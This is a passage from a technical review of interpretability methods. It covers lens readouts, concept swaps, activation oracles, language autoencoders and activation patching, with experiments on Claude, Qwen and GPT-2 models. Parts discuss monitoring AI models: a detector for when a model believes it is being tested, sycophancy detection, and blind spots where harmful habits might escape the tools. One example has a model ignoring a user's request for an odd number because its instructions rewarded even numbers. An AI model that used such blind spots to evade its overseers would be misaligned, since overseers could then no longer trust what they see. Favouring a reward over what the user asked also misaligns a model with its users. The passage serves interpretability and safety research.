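Because of this training goal, the tuned lens predicts the output well but is a poor guide to the steps before it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They number layers by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100. The answer to one question was "red", and reaching it required an unstated middle step, "Mars". The tuned lens gave "red" at every layer from 38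 onwards. The logit lens gave "Mars" and then "red", but before layer 58 it gave fragments such as "valea".

Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens only because of b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. An auditor who trusted the tuned lens would conclude that the model had the answer very early, even though the lens's advantage in those layers did not depend on the question.

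### The Jacobian lens

The same paper introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It reads an activation by its effect on what the model writes. Suppose a researcher slightly changes one entry of the activation at layer ℓ and token position t, and records how every entry of the final-layer vector changes at position t or a later position t′. Repeating this for each entry gives a table of rates of change, which mathematicians call a Jacobian. The J-lens averages these tables:

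J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over t, all t′ ≥ t, and all prompts

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. The result is one fixed matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual final steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" is the model's final rescaling and "softmax" turns logits into probabilities. Without J_ℓ, this would be the logit lens.

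The average matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a general disposition to say a word with whatever the concept is doing in that prompt. Suppose that in each of ten texts, strengthening "Texas" a little raises the logit for the word "Texas" by 1 at some later point. It also raises the logit for one other word by 3, and that word is different in each text, such as "Austin" in a text about the state's capital and "Houston" in one about its largest city. In any single text, the other word scores highest. Averaged over all ten, "Texas" still scores 1, while each of the other words scores only 0.3. Over a thousand texts with a thousand different uses, each of the other words would score only 0.003.

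Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out a general version of this argument. For a direction v of length 1 in activation space, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three quantities:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first, a(v), is the average size of the effect on the final layer when an activation moves along v. The other two, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how steady the effect is across later token positions (ρ_τ) and how similar it is across texts (ρ_c). The lens therefore favours content that changes slowly, such as the topic of a document, over content that changes with every word, such as the part of speech. On four open models, directions from the J-lens scored higher on all three measures than random directions.

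Ostrow and colleagues also point out that an average of Jacobians need not resemble any of the Jacobians averaged, and in the models they examined, it often didn't. A J-lens reading therefore describes what an activation would tend to do across many texts. It is only a starting point for finding out what the activation did in a particular decision.

The J-lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so almost any activation could be written as a mixture of them. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of activations that can be made by combining a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, in non-negative amounts. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of its variance. The rest holds most of the information, so the researchers had to test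 whether this small part matters.

### Swapping an unstated step

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the J-lens at intermediate layers although neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. They then exchanged "spider" for "ant" inside the model. If V holds the two J-lens vectors as columns, the procedure is

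c = V⁺h and h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, recovers the amounts c of "spider" and "ant" in the activation. Swapping these two amounts gives c′. Everything in the activation outside these two directions stays the same. After the swap, the model answered "6".

The team repeated this swap on 50 questions, each with one unstated step. The answer matching the new concept ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high for an edit to two directions among thousands, but the matching answer still didn't rank first in 30% to 46% of trials.

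The vector for "spider" might also partly represent "8", so swapping it could change the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the middle step with swaps of the final answer at different depths. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out "8".

They also built probes for the unstated concepts without the J-lens. Each probe was the average activation over prompts that implied a concept in different ways, minus the average over all the concepts. They split each probe into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. The table gives the results of swapping each of these on 90 questions.

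| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

This is direct evidence from a large commercial model that most of what a probe detects can have little effect on the answer. Even the more effective part of the probe failed to change the answer as predicted in 39% of trials.

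Success also depended heavily on the type of concept. When the team swapped one country for another in prompts about capitals, languages and other facts, the answer changed to match in 42 of 48 trials. Swapping number words worked in none of 48. Across all four categories, which also included months and animals, 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 when the team doubled the strength. Most failures occurred where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly before the swap.

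### Arithmetic, layer by layer

Some answers need more than one unstated step. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it correctly answered 49. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer were all absent from the J-lens in roughly the first third of the model. At the last token of the prompt, 21 reached the top of the ranking at around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 came first only in the final layers.

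To confirm this order without the lens, the researchers ran many prompts in which the first result was a different number, and added the difference in average activation to the residual stream at a single layer. This changed the answer only at around layer 71. Doing the same for the second result worked at around layer 79, and doing it for the final answer worked only in the last few layers.

Swaps on Sonnet 4.5 showed that later steps use the results of earlier ones. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, and replacing 21 with 63 favoured 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The lens also showed "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7). Swapping the 4 or the 17, however, had essentially no effect. The model evidently added them somehow outside the J-space, and the lens shows only the result.

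### What depends on the J-space

If the J-space carries the model's intermediate results, suppressing it should damage some abilities and spare others. At each token position, across a band of layers, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors. They did not remove vectors for words the model was already likely to produce next, so that they would disrupt its reasoning and not just its choice of words. They tested three strengths of suppression, which differed in the number of layers covered.

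Even at the heaviest setting, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, judging grammar and finding answers in a passage. Its score on questions with an unstated step fell to near zero. Its performance at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, recalling trivia and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, probably because the written steps took over holding the intermediate results.

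A more targeted experiment used eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
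| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Yes | Yes |

The J-lens showed the language's name about equally often in every type of task, including those where the swap made no difference. Like a probe, the lens can therefore detect information that the model doesn't use for the task.

A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When the model continued a text with a fixed line width, it broke lines in roughly the right places, so it must have been tracking their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. An empty reading is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't using a piece of information.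 Gurnee and colleagues accept that a harmful habit could also run outside the J-space if training had reinforced it enough, and they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring.

### Missing words and misleading ones

Each J-lens vector stands for one token, so the lens has no single entry for a concept whose name takes several tokens. "Photosynthesis" shows up only as the fragment "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to put together. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens", which they built from the model's average activation just before each of about 12,700 common words. It recovers longer words well but sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Neither the J-lens nor the template lens shows how concepts relate, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" in a list can't tell whether the model has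 connected the eight to the spider.

In roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens readings are mostly noise. The model may not yet have formed any concepts it could put into words, or the lens may fail to read them. One experiment suggests that the shift from noise to readable words at least partly reflects a change in the model. The researchers fed the model blends of two country names and measured, without the J-lens, which country the activation resembled. In early layers, the resemblance followed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, where readable words begin, the activation settled on one country or the other.

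Words can also appear in a reading without being a step in the model's reasoning. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" in a list, its readings already included "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". An auditor could easily build a false explanation from associations like these. A concept also appeared more often when a model was told to ignore it than when the prompt never mentioned it. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues couldn't interpret the top words, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

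The closest figure to an error rate comes from a simple detector the researchers built for Opus 4.6. It looks for moments when the model represents its situation as a test by comparing the lens scores for "fictional" and "simulation" with those of 100 unrelated words. The researchers checked it against a tool that describes activations in sentences, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions. A flagged position scored higher than an unflagged one about 85% of the time. Nobody knows at which positions the model actually represented its situation as a test, so this figure measures agreement between two imperfect tools. Because so few positions were flagged, any cut-off that caught most of them would very probably produce far more false alarms than hits.

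### Outside reviews and replications

Gurnee and colleagues work at Anthropic and ran these experiments on the company's own models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic announced both open-source code for the method and commentaries from invited experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability in *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers.

One invited reviewer, an interpretability researcher, distinguished between finding a model's variables and finding its algorithm. In the Dallas example, the J-lens might reveal that the model has a variable with the value "Texas", but it wouldn't reveal how the model got from "Dallas" to "Texas" or how it looks up a capital. Similarly, in the arithmetic example, the lens showed the results of the two additions but little of how the model computed them.

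The reviewer found the swaps on unstated steps the most convincing part of the paper, but considered a rival explanation for them. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general sense of "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris, without first identifying the country. Swapping "France" would then work because it swaps the Frenchness. If so, swapping "Paris" should be about as effective at the same layers, and on Anthropic's models it wasn't. But when the reviewer's team reproduced the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, they found some prompts where the two swaps were comparably effective, so the order of steps needs to be checked for each prompt.

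The reviewer had more doubts about experiments in which the model writes a long text after the intervention. Suppose researchers suppress "fake" and "test", and the model then behaves worse. The suppression may have changed how the model assessed its situation. Or it may only have stopped the model from writing that the situation looked like a test, and the missing sentence could have changed everything after it. Changing "8" to "6" avoids this problem because the answer is a single token. The reviewer rated the lens as clearly useful for generating hypotheses and less so for confirming them.

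Anyone can now try the readings on 36 open models, the largest being Llama 70B, using ready-made J-lenses on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. When a Qwen model answers the question about webs, the site shows "spiders" at the top of the list. Neuronpedia's developers warn that swaps easily overshoot in smaller models, which need edits at fewer layers.

*JLence*, a small personal code repository, contains a more systematic attempt on four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. On the largest model, which has 42 layers, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, with "France" close behind, while the logit lens did not rank "Paris" first until layer 31. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, language, continent and currency together.

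The evidence that the J-space has a special role didn't replicate. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing J-space directions cut scores on multi-step reasoning by 36%, but removing an equal number of random directions cut them by 32%. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" also made the model continue the passage in French, which hadn't happened on Sonnet 4.5. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the answer for Germany's capital to Beijing. *JLence* attributes these failures to the size of the models and to its simpler way of selecting J-space directions. Overshooting could also explain some of them. The repository is limited evidence because its code follows a secondary description of the method, but for models of this size, an auditor should compare any J-lens intervention with a random one of equal strength before drawing conclusions from it.

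## Translating internal states into sentences

A sentence can express how concepts relate, which a lens's list of words can't, so several research groups have tried using a second language model as a verbaliser. The verbaliser takes activations from the model under study, called the target, and describes them in ordinary language. It usually starts as a copy of the target so both represent concepts in roughly the same way.

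### Asking a model about an activation

The simplest design, *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024), involves no training. A researcher runs the target model on one prompt, copies the activation at a chosen layer and position, and pastes it over a placeholder in a second prompt, which the model then continues. For the Dallas sentence, the second prompt could be "The state that contains x is", with the activation from "Dallas" in place of x. But if the model continues with "Texas", the auditor has learned little, because the activation may have held only Dallas and the model could have worked out the state while answering.

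LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the verbaliser to answer questions about the target's activations. The activations come from conversations in which the target had an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, so the researchers knew the correct answers in advance. The verbaliser receives activations from part of a conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and training adjusts its weights until it answers correctly.

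Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept this idea but used more varied training data, about a million examples in all. They added yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, and a task in which the verbaliser predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it receives. An oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a row of placeholders and a question in plain words. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the target's activations at the placeholders:

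h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ × vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here hᵢ is the oracle's activation at placeholder i, and vᵢ is the activation from the target. The formula rescales vᵢ to the length of hᵢ, so the oracle can read activations from different layers without further adjustment.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best rival interpretability method. The prompts didn't contain the word, and the oracle hadn't been trained on activations from these models.

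*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the three designs on short texts. Each method received only the last token's activation and answered one question about the gist and one about a detail. On Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes scored 0.03 out of 1, the Activation Oracle 0.42 and LatentQA 0.48. Training evidently matters a great deal, though the oracle's more varied training data didn't help here. But these questions were about the text the target model had read, which an auditor already has.

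### A round trip through language

Nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions attached, so LatentQA and Activation Oracles have to learn from questions whose answers come from the text. Chalnev, in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, and a team at Anthropic independently found a way around this, which is to translate the activation into text and back again and compare the result with the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the Anthropic version. It consists of a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which is a copy of the target cut off at the layer the activation came from, with a learned linear map at the end. Training repeats four steps:

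1. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes several descriptions, each under 500 tokens long.
2. The reconstructor reads each description z, without seeing h, and produces a vector ĥ.
3. The software computes the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².
4. The reconstructor's weights change to reduce the error, and reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write the descriptions that led to small errors.

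The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its output is a choice of words, and the error doesn't directly show which words to change. If one description of a Dallas activation leads to an error of 0.3 and another to 0.5, training makes the first description more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

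An FVE of 0.7 means that the error is 30% of what one would get by always guessing the mean.

This procedure doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code in which an unrelated phrase stands for Texas, and the reconstruction would be just as good. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while their FVE kept rising. The team now begins by having Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty also discourages the verbaliser from straying far from its initial way of writing.

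The researchers checked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words, though this doesn't show whether the descriptions are true.

### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from the summer 2026 cohort of the MATS research programme, tested this directly. The researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal guesses and the other from deliberately false ones. Claude then judged whether the claims in the finished descriptions were true of the text.

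| Starting descriptions | FVE after training | Claims true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, 21% of the normal autoencoder's claims were true, so the training had also made it less accurate. Part of the explanation may be that both verbalisers usually got the last token right. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each guess, which concerns the last token, still reached an FVE of 0.67. The FVE can therefore be high even when only a few words of a guess are correct and the rest are made up.

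The project used a small model and relatively little data, and Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 does better. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, about 64% of the autoencoder's claims about themes are true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. It describes activations more accurately than the Qwen autoencoders but reconstructs them less well, with an FVE of only 0.61.

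Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how informative the descriptions are with five tests where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that the model could infer from the conversation. Scores rose during training on all three Claude models they studied, although some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test. The researchers acknowledge that a model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are better for comparing autoencoders than for showing that they reveal anything hidden. Over the same training, the descriptions became less well written, and their rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

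The team found two partial signs that a claim is true. True claims recur more often in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The deletion test is too noisy to show whether any individual claim is true. The team found both signs using claims about the text, which anyone can check, and it is unknown whether they hold for claims about what the model is thinking, which are the ones an auditor needs.

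### Verbalisers that guess

A verbaliser can get an answer right without reading anything the target model computed. It might recover the original text from the activations (text inversion) and reason from that, or it might use its own general knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested for both in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025).

The researchers began with a standard benchmark of facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. On Llama 3.1 8B, a LatentQA verbaliser averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also averaged 64% when given only the text and the question. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations and gave the result to a model that never saw the activations. That model also averaged about 64%. Success on this benchmark therefore can't show that a verbaliser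 gets anything from the activations beyond the text.

Li and colleagues next invented people with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained target models on their biographies. The prompts contained only a person's name. When the attributes matched the name's cultural associations, the LatentQA verbaliser got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. In a third version, the researchers used fantasy names and attributes, and varied which model had learned about the people.

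| Target trained on the fantasy facts | Verbaliser trained on the fantasy facts | LatentQA accuracy across the six attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% on all six |
| Yes | Yes | 15% to 33% |
| No | Yes | 12% to 45% |

The last row is the most damaging because the target had no information about these people, so a verbaliser that output only information from the target would have scored zero. But the rows aren't perfectly matched. The middle row's test used people held out of training and had at most ten possible answers per attribute, so guessing would have earned some points.

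The zeros in the first row may occur simply because the activations over a bare name hardly contain the attributes. In the middle test, simple probes trained on the target's activations averaged only about 25%. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled version with their own data and scored above the floor. Accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbaliser to 14% for the full oracle on open models, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The names gave no clue to the answers, so the oracles were probably reading some information from the activations, but they missed most of the information the targets had. When asked directly, the open targets answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly.

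### The same words in a different situation

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the public oracles for Qwen3 models on more realistic tasks. They point out that in around 600,000 of the million training examples, the oracle has to give words near the recorded position, which trains it in text inversion.

In one of their experiments, the target worked on 25 pairs of puzzles. One version in each pair was complete, and the other lacked a key fact, for example by giving a pool's area but not its length and width. The researchers took 54 bland snippets, such as "That means we only need to", from the target's reasoning on the complete puzzles and spliced them into its reasoning on the incomplete ones. The oracle therefore received activations over the same words in both cases, and only the target's situation differed.

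The oracle reported missing information for 59% of the snippets in the complete puzzles and 57% in the incomplete ones. It gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 pairs and correctly identified what was missing in at most one. This is strong evidence that the oracle relied on the words. The evidence would be even stronger if a probe confirmed that the activations over such bland words differ at all.

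The team also asked the oracle to predict the answer to arithmetic problems just before the target wrote it. The oracle kept giving "10" or "12", even for 1 + 1. But the activations came from halfway through the model, and in the arithmetic example that Gurnee and colleagues traced on Opus 4.5, even the first intermediate result didn't appear until about 70% of the way through. If Qwen works similarly, the oracle may have had no answer to read, which makes its failure less conclusive.

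When the researchers asked about politically censored topics, the oracle's answers were as good or better without any activations, because it is a fine-tuned Qwen model and could answer from its own training. On other tasks, about half its responses were too vague to be shown wrong, and some were made up. In one case, the target model was arranging plates around a table, and the oracle described it as considering the letters of "BANANA".

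One result does suggest that the oracle reads the target's internal states. When the researchers nudged the target very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text, while a language model reading the same text did not detect it.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that some of the failures come from how people score and train oracles. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, where a model adapts its answer to please the user, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But its relative preference for "Yes" separated sycophantic cases from others with an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The bias toward "No" probably doesn't fully explain the sycophancy results of Jakkli and colleagues, because they also reported AUCs and got only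 0.55 to 0.60.

The improvement in training seems more promising. Bauer and colleagues split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part using activations from the first. They chose questions that would be hard to answer from the first part's text alone. With this and other changes, the score on their own benchmark rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The oracles still hallucinate frequently.

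### Checks on a description

Repeating a question helps identify unreliable answers. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the answers were correct, but fewer than a fifth of cases met that threshold. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, also found agreement useful, but found that asking an oracle to state its own confidence was not.

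However, checking for agreement can't detect an oracle that gives the same answer regardless of its input. An oracle that answers "10" to every sum is perfectly consistent. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalisers on models that were each associated with a particular word. On one Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for models with a different word, which made the verbaliser look much better than it was on the "book" model.

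An auditor who wants to know whether a verbaliser is reading a property could run four controls:

- Give an ordinary language model the same text and question, without activations. If it does as well, the description adds nothing.
- Run the verbaliser with no activations, to see what it says from general knowledge.
- Keep the words fixed and change the hidden property, either through earlier context or by training the target on an invented fact that the verbaliser doesn't know.
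- Run the verbaliser on a target without the property and count how often it names the property anyway.

The conference version of Jakkli and colleagues' *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends that controls for text inversion and runs without activations become standard. Natural language autoencoders have some advantage here because they aren't asked leading questions. If an oracle answers yes when asked whether the user is Russian, the question itself may have prompted that answer. An autoencoder that mentions Russian had no such cue, though it could still have inferred it from the context.

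A verbaliser's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes fine-tuned oracles that confidently failed to name a particular concept, although an ordinary oracle could still recover it.

### What a confirmed description adds to a trace

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked some descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and at the line break the autoencoder's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's residual stream. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings,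 though the edit worked only about half the time.

The word "mouse" appeared in the edited description, so the edit might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, and had a larger effect than a random change to the activation. The description had apparently captured something the model used. However, the team couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

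A description that passes such checks gives the auditor a candidate step without anyone having to choose it in advance, and it can express a relation that a list of words can't. For the Dallas sentence, it might read "a city in Texas, with the state's capital expected next". But it describes only one activation, at one layer and position, so it wouldn't show whether "Texas" came from "Dallas", which heads or MLPs produced it, or what later layers did with it. The auditor also can't tell which part of the activation led the verbaliser to write "Texas".

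Describing every activation along the way would still leave these gaps, because the descriptions would show what is present at each point but not what caused what. It would also take a lot of compute. Each description takes about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens, even at a single layer.

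## Changing internal states to find causes and test for a logical procedure

To learn which parts of a model's internal state cause its answer, a researcher has to change them during a run and see what happens to the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" did this, but only after someone had read the concept in an activation. Researchers can also change one component after another until they find the ones that affect the answer, and then test whether those components carry out a particular procedure.

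### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

A researcher ablates a component, such as an attention head, by rerunning the model on the same input with a neutral value in place of that component's output. If the score for the right answer falls, the model was using that component.

Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on a different input. Take the Dallas sentence as the clean input and the same sentence about Chicago as the corrupted one. The score is the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "Springfield". With invented numbers, the procedure goes as follows:

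1. Run the model on the Dallas sentence and save its activations. The score is 4.
2. Run it on the Chicago sentence. The score is −2, because the model now prefers "Springfield".
3. Run the Chicago sentence again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one from the Dallas run, and let the later layers respond as usual. The score is now 2.5.

The recovery is the share of the gap between the two inputs that the patch restores:

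recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

A recovery of 0.75 doesn't mean that the component contributes three quarters of the effect, because if two components hold the same information, patching either one might give 0.75. Barez and colleagues also warn that the ratio can rise above 1 or fall below 0, and that it is unreliable when the clean and corrupted scores are close. With scores of 1 and 0.9, a shift of 0.2 would count as a recovery of 2.

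Patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of two prompts that differ only in naming Angela Merkel or Joe Biden. Patching between them can find the components that distinguish the two leaders, but it misses any that detect a political leader or prepare the model to name a country, because these have the same activations on both prompts. Patching between Dallas and Chicago would also miss a component that only detects the word "capital".

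Patching a head also changes the input to everything after it, so a high recovery doesn't show which later component passed the effect on. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate these routes. To test the connection from head A to a later head B, a researcher does the following:

1. Run both inputs and save the activations.
2. Work out what B would receive on the original input if A's output came from the other input and every other head kept its original output.
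3. Give B that altered input, and let everything after B respond normally.

Any change in the score must have travelled from A to B without passing through another head.

A model has a great many such connections. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counts roughly 32,000 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. A program called ACDC automates the search by working back from the output, patching one connection at a time and discarding those whose effect falls below a threshold. What remains is a circuit, the subset of components and connections said to carry out the behaviour. Edge attribution patching is faster because it only estimates each effect:

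estimated effect = gradient × (clean signal − corrupted signal)

Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all connections at once. The backward pass computes the gradient of the score for each connection. However, according to Barez and colleagues, the estimate may miss nonlinear effects and interactions between connections.

### Neutral values and backup components

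The result of an ablation depends on which value the researcher treats as neutral. Suppose a head adds 5 to the score on one sentence, 4 on average over a set of reference sentences, and 3 on one particular reference sentence. Replacing the 5 with zero lowers the head's contribution by 5, replacing it with the average lowers it by 1, and replacing it with the value from the particular reference sentence lowers it by 2.

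| Replacement for the head's output | What the head still adds | Drop in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 |
| Average over the reference sentences | 4 | 1 |
| Output on that one reference sentence | 3 | 2 |

Replacing the head's output with zero removes everything the head contributes, including what stays the same across sentences. It may also disrupt later components that rely on the head's usual output, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that the other two replacements delete only information that varies across the reference sentences. Researchers can use them to isolate a narrow task while leaving general grammar processing alone. A claim that a head matters is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the replacement and the reference sentences.

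Replacing a head's output with its average can also lead to a different conclusion than replacing it with its value from another sentence. Suppose a head outputs +1 on half the sentences and −1 on the other half, and a later component responds only to the output's absolute value. The average is 0, which the head never produces, so inserting it switches the later component off. Inserting the value from any other sentence has no effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes mean ablation, which inserts the average activation, from resample ablation, which inserts many different activations and averages their effects.

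A backup component can hide a cause, whatever replacement value the researcher chooses. Suppose head A adds 3 to the score, and head B adds nothing while A is working but 2.8 when A is off. Ablating A lowers the score by only 0.2, so A looks unnecessary even though it was adding 3. Path patching from A straight to the output would show the full effect of 3, because it keeps B's output unchanged.

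Redundancy can also make patching and ablation give conflicting results, even when no component changes its behaviour. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised model in which several components carry the same information. Patching any one of them can flip the decision, but ablating any one may not, because the others still carry the information. An auditor who ablates only one component at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

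### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed path patching for the best-known study that uses these methods. They examined how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that mentions Mary and John going to a store and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. On 100,000 such sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The difference averaged 3.56 across all the sentences.

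The team proposed that the model follows a three-step procedure:

1. Find all the names in the sentence.
2. Discard any name that appears twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

They attributed this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups.

| Group | What its heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
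| Induction heads | Do the same job using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | Pass this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

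The researchers worked backwards from the output. They used path patching from each head to the logits and found three name movers, which on average gave 59% of their attention to the indirect object. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name ranked among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching these made the name movers attend more to "John".

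One experiment tested whether, in the second step, the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the name "John" or the position where it first appeared. When the team replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences that had different names in the same positions, the score hardly changed. Changing the position information lowered it almost as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore mainly pass on the position for later heads to avoid.

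When the researchers ablated all three name movers together, the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. Only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers before the ablation.

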